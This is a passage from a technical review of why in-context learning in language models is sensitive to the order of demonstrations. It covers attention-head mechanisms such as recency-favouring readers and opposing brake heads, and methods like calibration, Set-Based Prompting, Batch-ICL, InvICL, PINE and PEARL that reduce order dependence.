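The recency test is more informative because every order contains the same label tokens. Yu and Ananiadou moved the two "foo" demonstrations from the end of the prompt to the beginning, keeping the query and its correct answer, "foo". Attention to "foo" tokens fell in the "foo" heads, and attention to "bar" tokens rose in the "bar" heads. When they removed the effect of position from the heads' attention scores, nearby label tokens lost attention and distant ones gained it, so position favours later labels in these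 heads.

They then measured how much removing the position term reduced the spread of accuracy across four label orders: bar-bar-foo-foo, foo-bar-bar-foo, bar-foo-foo-bar and foo-foo-bar-bar. With a gain of 0.2 nats per place, "foo" would get 60%, 51%, 49% and 40% of the attention to labels, respectively. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the orders, in percentage points.

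| | Financial news | AG News | Amazon reviews | Hate speech | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, normal | 37 | 42 | 26 | 22 | 30 |
| Llama-7B, position term removed | 31 | 39 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-J, normal | 39 | 27 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
| GPT-J, position term removed | 36 | 16 | 42 | 40 | 35 |

These spreads are large partly because the correct answer was always "foo". A model that favoured the last label would score higher on orders ending in "foo" and lower on the others, with no queries from the other class to offset the change. The figures therefore measure how often the model answered "foo" more than how well it could tell the classes apart.

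On average, removing the position term cut the spread by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. In Llama-7B, the improvement ranged from 3 points on AG News to 12 on SST-2.

One reason may be that the intervention covered only twelve heads, out of 1,024 in Llama-7B and 448 in GPT-J, so other heads could still attend more to late labels. Yu and Ananiadou suggest another reason. In the shallow layers, the final position collects information from the demonstrations as well as the query, and it may collect more from nearby demonstrations. If the last two demonstrations are about business, the encoding of a sports query would shift slightly towards business, and heads in the deep layers would then match it more closely to the business labels.

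The attention measurements support this. Removing the position term reduced the spread of the heads' attention across orders by 40.1% in Llama and 37.7% in GPT-J, so most of it remained. Position could no longer directly affect the scores inside these heads, so the remaining differences must have come from the states the heads read, either at the final position or at the label tokens.

### Readers that favour recent labels, and brakes that oppose them

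Gao and Gao found the same bias toward late labels in Qwen3-4B, along with a group of heads that counteracts it. In the reader heads, the attention score of a label token rises by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first demonstration to the last. The last label token therefore gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an equally well-matched one in the first demonstration.

This is less than half the 1.83 nats that one late label needs to outweigh three earlier ones. If a four-demonstration prompt had a gradient of 0.85 nats, the "Negative" token in PPPN would get 36% of the attention to labels. Readers with this gradient could not by themselves produce the behaviour of GPT-3 2.7B. But the models differ, and nobody measured the corresponding gradient in GPT-3. The worked example with balanced labels is closer to Qwen's behaviour, since its gain of 0.2 nats per place adds up to 0.6 nats over four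 demonstrations.

Even a gradient of this size matters if the labels come in blocks. Spread evenly over twelve demonstrations, six of one class followed by six of the other, it favours the later class by 0.27 to 0.46 nats. Gao and Gao estimate a single reader's preference for the query's class at only 0.2 to 0.4 nats, although the most selective readers have a much stronger preference. When the query belongs to the earlier class, many readers could therefore attend about equally to the right and wrong labels, or even more to the wrong ones.

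#### The effect of removing the brakes

The opposing heads, called brake heads, write against the label the model saw most recently. Gao and Gao identified 24 of them in layers 22 to 34. Removing all 24 on new prompts raised the mean margin by 1.39 nats (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), nearly tripling it. Removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22 nats. Without the brake heads, the model preferred whichever label came last.

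The large average gain of 1.39 nats means that the brakes also suppress correct answers in general, so the gain alone does not measure recency bias. If the brakes only subtracted a fixed amount from the last label, removing them would help on prompts where that label is correct and hurt on the others, and the average would not change if both kinds of prompt were equally common. The gain fits Gao and Gao's description of the brakes as heads that push against a label the model is copying. The better evidence of a role in recency is how the margin varied with the position of the last matching demonstration after the brakes were removed.

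For the same reason, the unchanged mean margin after shuffling twelve demonstrations does not rule out a strong recency bias, which could raise the margin on some prompts and lower it on others. The margin shifted by more than a nat on half of the prompts, which is more informative than the unchanged mean.

Gao and Gao attribute these shifts to the readers. But the brakes roughly cancel the readers' preference at this prompt length, so a steady recency bias can't fully explain the shifts. The brakes may cancel the preference less well on some prompts than they do on average. The new order may also have changed what the label tokens contain or how the model encodes the query. Copying the label tokens' states from one order to the other, while leaving each token at its new position, would help separate these possibilities.

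#### Six demonstrations and twelve

The balance between the readers and the brakes depends on the length of the prompt. With six demonstrations, the brakes push the model away from recent labels, while with twelve they offset the pull of the readers and keep the model neutral. Gao and Gao report that the effect of order changes sign between the two lengths in both Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. An order that helps with six demonstrations might therefore hurt with twelve, even in the same model with the same pair of labels.

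The brakes also differ between models. In SmolLM3, three heads account for most of the order effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correction for recency is spread across many heads, so removing heads one at a time would not reveal it. No single head changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats when removed, but removing 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats on prompts with twelve demonstrations, compared with 0.12 for random heads. With six demonstrations, removing the 24 brakes raised it by 0.57 nats.

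#### A failed prediction about training

Gao and Gao expected training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, because recency bias lowers accuracy on those prompts. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B for 400 steps with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model's existing weights. They trained one version on prompts with many demonstrations and the other on prompts with few.

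Fine-tuning made the readers about three times as important in both versions but did not strengthen the brakes. Removing the brakes after fine-tuning raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the many-demonstration version and 1.44 in the other, close to the 1.39 nats in the original model. How the brakes arise in training is still unknown. If recency bias depends on the balance between readers and brakes, both fine-tuned models should favour recent labels more than the original does, unless the readers' position gradient also changed.

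### When one demonstration contradicts the rest

On a softmax account, a majority of correct demonstrations should usually outweigh one with a wrong answer, but the wrong one should do more damage where attention is strongest. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, created such conflicts in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the demonstrations were sums with a question mark in place of the operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and the model had to infer whether it meant plus, minus or times. In the other, invented words stood for colours and objects. Without demonstrations, the models did little better than chance, so they had to get the rule from the prompt.

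Changing a single demonstration to follow another rule lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when the other seven demonstrations were correct. The effect also appeared in the Qwen models, which reasoned step by step before answering.

The wrong rule influenced the answers directly. On the operator task, when the change turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer followed the wrong demonstration's operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Picking at random between the two wrong operators would give 50%, so the effect is clear but smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

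#### What decides which rule wins

The damage from a wrong demonstration depended partly on its position. Jiao and colleagues traced the conflict through two groups of attention heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend unequally to different positions, and their output changes sharply when a demonstration they attend to is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, reduce their support for the correct rule when a wrong demonstration is present. On this account, the model follows the wrong rule if the vulnerability heads give its demonstration enough weight and the susceptible heads then fail to favour the rule that most demonstrations follow.

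Decoding the residual stream layer by layer gives a rough idea of the outcome. When one of four demonstrations used the wrong rule, the last layer shown gave the correct operator a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. The wrong rule's share of the two was therefore 36%, compared with the 25% it would have had if all four demonstrations were weighted equally. Attention to late positions could have raised its share, but so could a demonstration whose numbers happened to resemble the query's.

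Removing heads supports a causal role for both groups, though the effects were uneven. Removing eight vulnerability heads from Llama-3.2-3B improved accuracy by a relative 11.1%, the largest gain for that group. The largest gain for susceptible heads was 10.3%, from removing five in Qwen3-0.6B. In Qwen3-4B, removing heads from either group improved accuracy by at most 2%. Removing random heads lowered accuracy in every model.

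Removing vulnerability heads also made the damage more even across positions, reducing its variance by 12% to 22.5%, but its standard deviation by only 6% to 12%. As in the experiments on Llama-7B and GPT-J, removing a few heads with a position preference left most of the effect of position in place.

Gao and Gao suggest that their brakes determine which of two recent labels wins in conflicts like these, but neither study tested that. Jiao and colleagues measured attention to whole demonstrations rather than to label tokens, and looked for heads that weaken the correct answer rather than heads that oppose the latest label. The two susceptible heads they name in Qwen3-4B are not among the strongest readers or brakes that Gao and Gao list. The brakes might still help settle a conflict, and removing them from the model when it is given prompts with one wrong demonstration would show whether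 they do.

### How strongly different models favour recent evidence

Coin flips offer a simpler comparison between models because there is no query to match. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave models a sequence of 100 results and asked for the probability that the next would be heads. The first 50 flips came from a coin that landed on heads 75% of the time, and the rest from one that did so 25% of the time. They then fitted a rule that keeps a running count of heads and tails and multiplies both counts by a discount *γ* before adding each new result:

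$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + I(\text{heads}) \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + I(\text{tails})$$

*I* is 1 if that result has just occurred and 0 otherwise. The predicted probability of heads is *α*/(*α* + *β*). With a discount of 1, all flips count equally. A discount below 1 acts like a position term in the softmax that grows by −ln *γ* nats per place. The threshold of 0.61 nats corresponds to a discount of about 0.54. If we ignore the model's initial preference, one tail outweighs the three heads before it when the discount is below this value.

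| Model | Fitted discount | Equivalent gain per place | Last flip outweighs the three before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.18 nats | Yes |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.12 nats | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.76 nats | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.71 nats | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.37 nats | No |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 0.13 nats | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.13 nats | No |
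| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 0.09 nats | No |

The models fall on both sides of the threshold. Instruction tuning made Llama and Gemma discount older flips more heavily, but made Mistral discount them less. A user therefore couldn't predict the strength of a model's recency bias just from knowing whether it was instruction-tuned.

These discounts describe only the models' answers. Gupta and colleagues also compared attention with predictions, using sequences in which the middle flips came from a different coin than the outer ones. Total attention to either group of flips was almost uncorrelated with how far the prediction was from the ideal one (correlations of 0.02 and −0.03). They concluded that the amount of attention hardly affects how the model updates.

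This is a reason not to equate attention with influence, but it doesn't refute the softmax account. Total attention includes heads that don't copy any outcome, so it could obscure a few heads that do. The comparison also measured how accurate the prediction was, not which outcome it favoured. The softmax account predicts that more attention to recent tails, in heads that copy them, makes the model more likely to answer "tails".

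### Why good orders might be specific to a model

The balance between readers and brakes could help explain why a demonstration order that works well on one model often fails on another. A model favours recent labels if the readers have the stronger effect, and earlier ones if the brakes do. Two models with the same preference between the label words could therefore need opposite orders.

Suppose two models both have a standing preference of 0.3 nats for "Positive", and their readers push the answer 0.4 nats towards the label of the last two demonstrations. In one model the brakes push back by 0.1 nats, and in the other by 0.7. The table gives the total push towards "Positive", excluding the evidence in the query.

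| | PPNN | NNPP |
|---|---|---|
| Weak brakes | 0 | +0.6 |
| Strong brakes | +0.6 | 0 |

The model with weak brakes does best when the negative demonstrations come last, and the model with strong brakes does best when they come first. Differences in label preference or in the readers' position gradient can produce the same reversal, so a reversal alone would not show that the brakes caused it.

This explanation is a hypothesis. None of these studies measured both the strength of the brakes and the best orders in the same models. The evidence that the balance varies comes mainly from a survey of four Qwen3 base models, in which Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time and added up the effects.

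| Qwen3 base model | Readers: heads and summed effect | Brakes: heads and summed effect | Brakes relative to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 70, −2.08 nats | 13, +0.82 nats | 39% |
| 1.7B | 48, −2.60 nats | 13, +1.21 nats | 47% |
| 4B | 89, −4.69 nats | 56, +3.76 nats | 80% |
| 8B | 103, −5.94 nats | 32, +3.27 nats | 55% |

The ratio varies by a factor of two within one family and does not rise steadily with size. The survey counted any head whose removal raised the margin as a brake, and many of these heads suppress the meaning of the label words. The ratios therefore show that the two groups change at different rates, but they do not measure how strongly each model corrects for recency.

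Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. They gave base and instruction-tuned versions of four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a list of 500 random words, repeated the middle one, and measured the probability of every word in the list as the next token. Llama, Mistral and Gemma slightly favoured words near the end. Removing 100 attention heads tended to strengthen this preference, as one would expect if some of those heads had been suppressing it. But removing 100 heads also damages a model in other ways, and favouring recent words may simply be what remains when more precise retrieval fails.

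A direct test would change the strength of the brakes within one model while keeping its label words and readers the same. If the model has a fixed preference for "Positive", the hypothesis predicts that gradually weakening the brakes should move the best label pattern from NNPP towards PPNN. If the overall margin rose but the ranking of the patterns stayed the same, something else would have to explain why good orders fail to transfer.

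## Removing order dependence as a test of its cause

Researchers have built several methods to make in-context learning less sensitive to demonstration order, mostly to raise accuracy. Each method also tests a possible cause of this sensitivity. If a method removes one way that order can affect the answer, any sensitivity that remains must have another cause.

### Correcting the output

The simplest remedy leaves the model alone and adjusts its output probabilities. Zhao and colleagues called their version contextual calibration. They kept the demonstrations, replaced the query with an empty input such as "N/A", and recorded which label the model favoured. After "Subpar acting" (negative) and "Beautiful film" (positive), GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A", where an unbiased model would give 50%. The correction is

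$$\hat{q} = \text{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \text{diag}(\hat{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \qquad b = 0$$

where *p̂* holds the label probabilities for the real query and *p̂*<sub>cf</sub> those for the content-free one. In effect, it divides each label's probability by the probability that the label got for "N/A", and the larger result wins.

Suppose the model assigns a real review a probability of 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". The correction is the same as raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618, or subtracting 0.48 nats from its log-odds.

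With four demonstrations, calibration raised the accuracy of GPT-3 175B on AG News from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation from 10.9 points to 1.3. On TREC, it raised the accuracy of GPT-3 2.7B from 25.8% to 38.6%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 11.5 points to 13.2. These standard deviations are across different sets of demonstrations, each in an arbitrary order, so they don't measure sensitivity to order alone.

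In the test by Lu and colleagues, which did vary order by itself, a large variance remained after calibration. The earlier sum for the log-odds, *e* + *c* + *r* + *u*, helps to interpret this. Subtracting the log-odds of "N/A" under the same order gives

$$\ell(x,\pi) - \ell(\text{N/A},\pi) = e(x) - e(\text{N/A}) + u(x,\pi) - u(\text{N/A},\pi)$$

Calibration cancels both the model's baseline bias *c* and the push from the label sequence *r*. The term *e*(N/A) may not be zero, but it is the same in every order. So if order only added a constant push, calibration would make every order give the same answers. (Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities from three empty inputs, which makes the cancellation approximate.) The variance that Lu and colleagues still saw after calibration therefore suggests that order affects real queries differently from empty ones.

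That does not require any change in the information the label tokens hold. In the earlier example, a head's attention score rises by 0.2 nats per place. For an empty query that matches neither class, the "Positive" tokens get 40% of the attention to labels under PPNN and 60% under NNPP. For a review that matches the positive demonstrations by 2 nats, those shares are 83% and 92%. Reordering shifts the empty query's attention by 20 points but the review's by only 9, so a correction based on the empty query would be too large for the review.

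Accuracy after calibration also depends on the choice of empty input. On SST-2 with one demonstration, it ranged from 69.1% with "the" to 79.4% with "the man."

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, used inputs that look more like the real ones. Their domain-context calibration draws random words from the task's own unlabelled texts, as many as an average text contains, and repeats this 20 times. With *C* for the demonstrations and *r*<sub>j</sub> for the random texts, the answer is

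$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid r_j, C)}$$

The random texts reveal a bias that "N/A" does not. GPT-J rated "hate" and "neutral" about equally likely on random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 95% on random words from a hate-speech dataset. On three datasets of tweets, GPT-J's average macro-F1, a score that weights all classes equally, was 50.8 without calibration, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with the new method.

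A bias from the task's vocabulary doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations, so removing it can raise accuracy without making the model less sensitive to order. The method would still allow a fairer version of Lu and colleagues' test. If the variance between orders remained after a correction based on realistic inputs, a poor choice of empty input would be a less likely explanation. Fei and colleagues changed the demonstrations between runs and did not report the effect of order separately.

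### Keeping the demonstrations apart

Set-Based Prompting can block a route that order information takes inside the model, and it needs no training. Calibration can't do this because it acts after the model has finished computing. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) changes the attention mask so that no demonstration can attend to any other, and restarts the position numbers at the same value for each demonstration. The position numbers for the text after the demonstrations continue from the end of the longest one.

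In the running prompt, the label token after "Beautiful film" would then have the same state in all 24 orders, because it has the same position and attends to the same text. The final position still attends to all four demonstrations, but it computes the same weighted sum in every order. The same argument holds at every layer, so the guarantee covers any prompt and any weights.

The guarantee does not cover accuracy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues mainly reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, they compared the method with all 24 orders of the four options. With the method, the Llama 2 models scored within or above the middle half of their scores across those orders, but Llama 3 scored about as low as it did with its worst order.

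A small test of Set-Based Prompting used four labelled statements about finance as demonstrations. Three had the same label, and the one with the other label came either first or last. With Set-Based Prompting, the model often got more queries right than the number it had got right in at least one of the two orders, so it must have got some queries right that it had got wrong in both. Majority label bias could still affect these answers, since three of the four labels were the same.

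*Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) runs the model once for each demonstration, with only that demonstration and the query in the prompt. At one chosen layer, it averages the attention outputs at the final position across these runs. It then puts the average into a run that contains only the query, which gives the answer. An average doesn't depend on order, so this method is also exactly invariant.

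Batch-ICL runs each demonstration separately, which removes several possible causes of the order effect at once. It cuts the links between demonstrations, and label tokens no longer compete for attention in a single softmax. Each label token is also equally close to the query, and the query's encoding can't favour the last demonstration. We therefore can't tell from Batch-ICL's invariance to order which of these caused the order effect.

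Zhang and colleagues tested every order of two to five SST-2 demonstrations on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Batch-ICL beat 60% to 90% of the orders, and with two or three demonstrations it beat the best order. With four demonstrations, average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 58.7% on the smaller model and from 63.8% to 69.7% on the larger. Both baselines are low for SST-2, and Batch-ICL used 300 extra labelled examples to choose the layer.

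A later comparison was less favourable. In *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large separately for each method and tested each resulting model with eight demonstrations. The table gives average scores over seven groups of tasks. The last column covers only tasks from domains absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Method | Each demonstration can draw on | All test tasks | New domains |
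|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompting | Earlier demonstrations | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| Parallel Context Windows | Only itself | 38.1 | 42.0 |
| SAICL | Itself and the query | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| Batch-ICL | Itself, in a separate run | 30.7 | 29.3 |
| Prefix attention | All demonstrations | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| InvICL | All other demonstrations | 42.4 | 48.4 |

All the methods except normal prompting are invariant to order, but only InvICL, Fang and colleagues' own method, scored higher than normal prompting on average. Removing order sensitivity evidently doesn't guarantee a better classifier, since even a model that always answers "Positive" is invariant to order.

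#### Why isolation can cost accuracy

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons why isolating parts of a prompt might hurt performance: the model does less computation, it has less information when processing each part, and the inputs are unlike those in its training data. For example, ordinary text never has several tokens at the same position.

The second reason fits the finding that links between demonstrations help Gemma-2 when some are ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues also restored some interaction between demonstrations in a second version of Batch-ICL, which averages the runs at several successive layers, so that each run continues from a state shaped by all the demonstrations. With four SST-2 demonstrations, averaging at ten layers instead of one raised accuracy from 58.8% to 67.8% on the smaller Llama 2 model and from 70.2% to 76.3% on the larger. But they picked the best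 starting layer for each test item, so these figures are upper limits, and the extra averaging may have helped for reasons other than the restored interaction.

There is also evidence for the third reason. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) shows that training on prompts in the Set-Based Prompting format considerably raises the method's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The options still can't attend to one another after fine-tuning, so missing information can't explain the part of the accuracy loss that fine-tuning recovers. Unfamiliar inputs probably explain some of it, although the training may also have improved the model's question answering in general.

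### Sharing information without an order

Demonstrations can attend to one another without making the answer depend on their order, provided that the mask treats them all alike. Fang and colleagues prove that only three masks do this. In each, either all demonstrations can attend to themselves or none can, and either all can attend to the others or none can. The fourth combination is excluded because it would leave the demonstrations with nothing to attend to. The causal mask does not treat demonstrations alike, because it lets the second attend to the first but not the reverse.

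The most obvious way to remove order dependence is to let every demonstration attend to the whole set, which is prefix attention in the table. Fang and colleagues argue that this loses a training signal. With a causal mask, a model can learn by predicting each demonstration's label from the demonstrations before it. With prefix attention, that label is already visible, so the model learns nothing from predicting it.

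InvICL avoids this by including every demonstration twice. In the first copy, each demonstration attends only to itself. In the second, it attends to the first copies of all the others but not to its own. The query then attends to the second copies. Position numbers restart for each demonstration, as in Set-Based Prompting. The prompt is nearly twice as long, but on GPT-2 Large the time per prediction barely changed (22.0 milliseconds against 21.9).

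Fang and colleagues also tested the new mask and the equal positions separately. They measured order sensitivity as the share of predictions that changed when they randomly reordered the demonstrations. The scores come from one of the seven groups of tasks.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Score | Predictions changed by reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mask and positions | 43.4 | 25% |
| Equal positions only | 38.4 | 30% |
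| New mask only | 44.8 | 10% |
| Both | 45.1 | 0% |

Either source of order information, the position signal or the causal mask, is enough to make the model order-sensitive. Equalising the positions alone didn't help, which is unsurprising because a decoder can recover positions from the causal mask. With the new mask in place, equalising the positions removed the remaining 10%. The position signal's contribution therefore looks slightly negative if one equalises the positions first, but 10 percentage points if one changes the mask first.

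The drop from 25% to 10% does not measure the share of the order effect that runs through links between demonstrations. The new mask also adds links from later demonstrations to earlier ones and gives the model a second copy of each demonstration. Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned every version separately, so each could learn to rely on whatever order information it still had.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran a similar comparison without fine-tuning, on 20 MMLU subjects with the options in normal and reversed order. Changing only the mask reduced the variation much more than changing only the positions did, although the size of the effect differed between models. This agrees with the GPT-2 result, but answer options need to be compared with each other more than demonstrations do.

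Identical position codes may work better in a model trained with them from the start. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that, among small transformers trained on linear regression, those with identical position codes performed best when the test data differed from the training data.

#### Keeping distinct positions

Invariance is also possible without equal positions. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, which lets the documents in a prompt attend to one another in both directions and gives them new positions that don't depend on their original order. For each document, PINE computes how strongly it would attend to every other document without a position signal. It then places the most relevant ones nearest and treats the document itself as the last. PINE ranks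 the documents in the same way for the text that follows them.

The relevance scores don't depend on the order in which the user lists the documents, so the new positions don't either. By induction, the states in every layer are also independent of this order, but only if the method applies to every attention head and every token. Sorting adds time, and with 20 documents the unoptimised code took about eight times as long as normal inference.

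PINE's tests cover pairs of answers, retrieved documents, molecular properties and the conditions in mathematics problems, but not demonstrations, so its effect on the accuracy of in-context learning is unknown. When Llama 3 8B had to choose the better of two answers to a reasoning question, it scored 65.3% with normal prompting in random order, 56.5% with the answers isolated at equal positions, and 73.4% with PINE. Isolation may have lowered the score so much because comparing two answers requires information from both.

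With retrieved documents, PINE only slightly changed the average accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Accuracy was 1.2 points higher than with normal prompting when there were 10 documents and 2.0 points lower when there were 20. PINE's advantage was that moving the document with the answer no longer affected accuracy.

### Training against bad orders

A model can also learn to be less sensitive to order while keeping the normal mask and positions. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over the orders that happen to appear in the training data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, instead minimised the loss under difficult orders:

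$$\min_\theta \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(\theta;\, \pi(\text{demonstrations}),\, x,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π for an order of the demonstrations. Trying every order would take too long, so a second, smaller network learns to propose orders on which the language model performs poorly. The two networks train in turn, and only the language model is kept afterwards.

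Chen, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 13 tasks and tested it on four others. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The "worst" score is the lowest that any demonstration order gave for each query.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary fine-tuning: average, worst | PEARL: average, worst | Gap, ordinary | Gap, PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
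| 2 | 57.3, 49.4 | 62.9, 56.4 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 57.8, 38.3 | 63.1, 46.9 | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 59.7, 30.6 | 63.1, 39.6 | 29.1 | 23.5 |

With four demonstrations, PEARL raised the worst score by 9.0 points, but 3.4 of those points came from a higher average. About four fifths of the gap between the average and worst scores remained, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Randomly shuffling the demonstrations during ordinary fine-tuning raised the worst score less, to 31.8 with four demonstrations, and lowered the average to 57.7.

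The gap grows with the number of demonstrations partly because there are more orders to choose from, with two possible orders for two demonstrations and 24 for four. No single order performs as badly as the worst scores, since the worst order can differ between queries.

Training can reduce order dependence more in a simpler setting. In a small GPT-2 model that learned linear functions from scratch, PEARL reduced the gap between average and worst error with five demonstrations from 3.75 to 0.46. The causal mask and position signal remained, so order could still affect the internal states, but the model had evidently learned weights that made its predictions less sensitive to those differences.

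This kind of training doesn't target a particular route, so its success can't show which one it changed. The reader heads might have stopped favouring late labels, the label tokens' contents might have become more stable, or later layers might have learned to cancel the difference. Measuring how much the reader heads favour late labels before and after training would test the first possibility.

### A test for the label tokens

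Exact invariance shows that order affects the answer only through the mask and the position signal, but not which tokens are responsible. Set-Based Prompting, InvICL and PINE change the states of reviews and template words as well as those of label tokens, and Batch-ICL also changes how the query is encoded. Anchor re-weighting acts on label tokens alone, but the original experiments didn't include fitting it on one order and testing it on another.

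A test of label tokens would have to change only their part in the computation. Given a query and two orders of the same demonstrations, A and B, an experimenter could run the model on order A and save the keys and values at the label tokens. They would then run it on order B, replacing each label token's keys and values with those saved for the same demonstration. In a model with rotary position embedding, they should save the keys before the rotation and rotate them for their new positions, so that the contents come from order A but the distances match order B.

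If *m* is the margin and B←A is the run on order B with the contents from order A, the share of the order effect that the label tokens' contents carry is roughly

$$1 - \frac{\sum_x \left| m_A(x) - m_{B \leftarrow A}(x) \right|}{\sum_x \left| m_A(x) - m_B(x) \right|}$$

Suppose a query has a margin of 1.2 nats in order A and −0.4 in order B. If the copied contents raise the second margin to 0.6, they remove 1.0 of the 1.6-nat difference between the orders, or about 63%. Taking absolute values keeps shifts in opposite directions from cancelling out, which happens in Qwen3-4B's mean margin.

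The theorem of Gao and Gao doesn't guarantee this result, because the reviews and template words would keep their states from order B.

A second run would keep the label tokens' contents from order B and restore only the attention that each label token received from the final position in order A. If this closed the gap and copying the contents did not, the order effect would come from how strongly the model attends to its anchors. The shares of the gap closed by the two runs need not add up to 100%, because changing a label token's key also changes the attention it receives.

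Applying the same procedure to the colons before the labels and the line breaks after them would provide a comparison. If copying those states closed the gap just as well, label tokens would have no special role in the order effect, even if the model needs them to classify. Swapping two demonstrations with the same label would again be especially useful.

An intervention that made the model ignore the query could look like a partial success under the formula, so the experimenter should check that the patched model still separates positive reviews from negative ones. The experimenter could also copy states between two orders that already give the same margin, because any change in the answer would then come from the copying itself.
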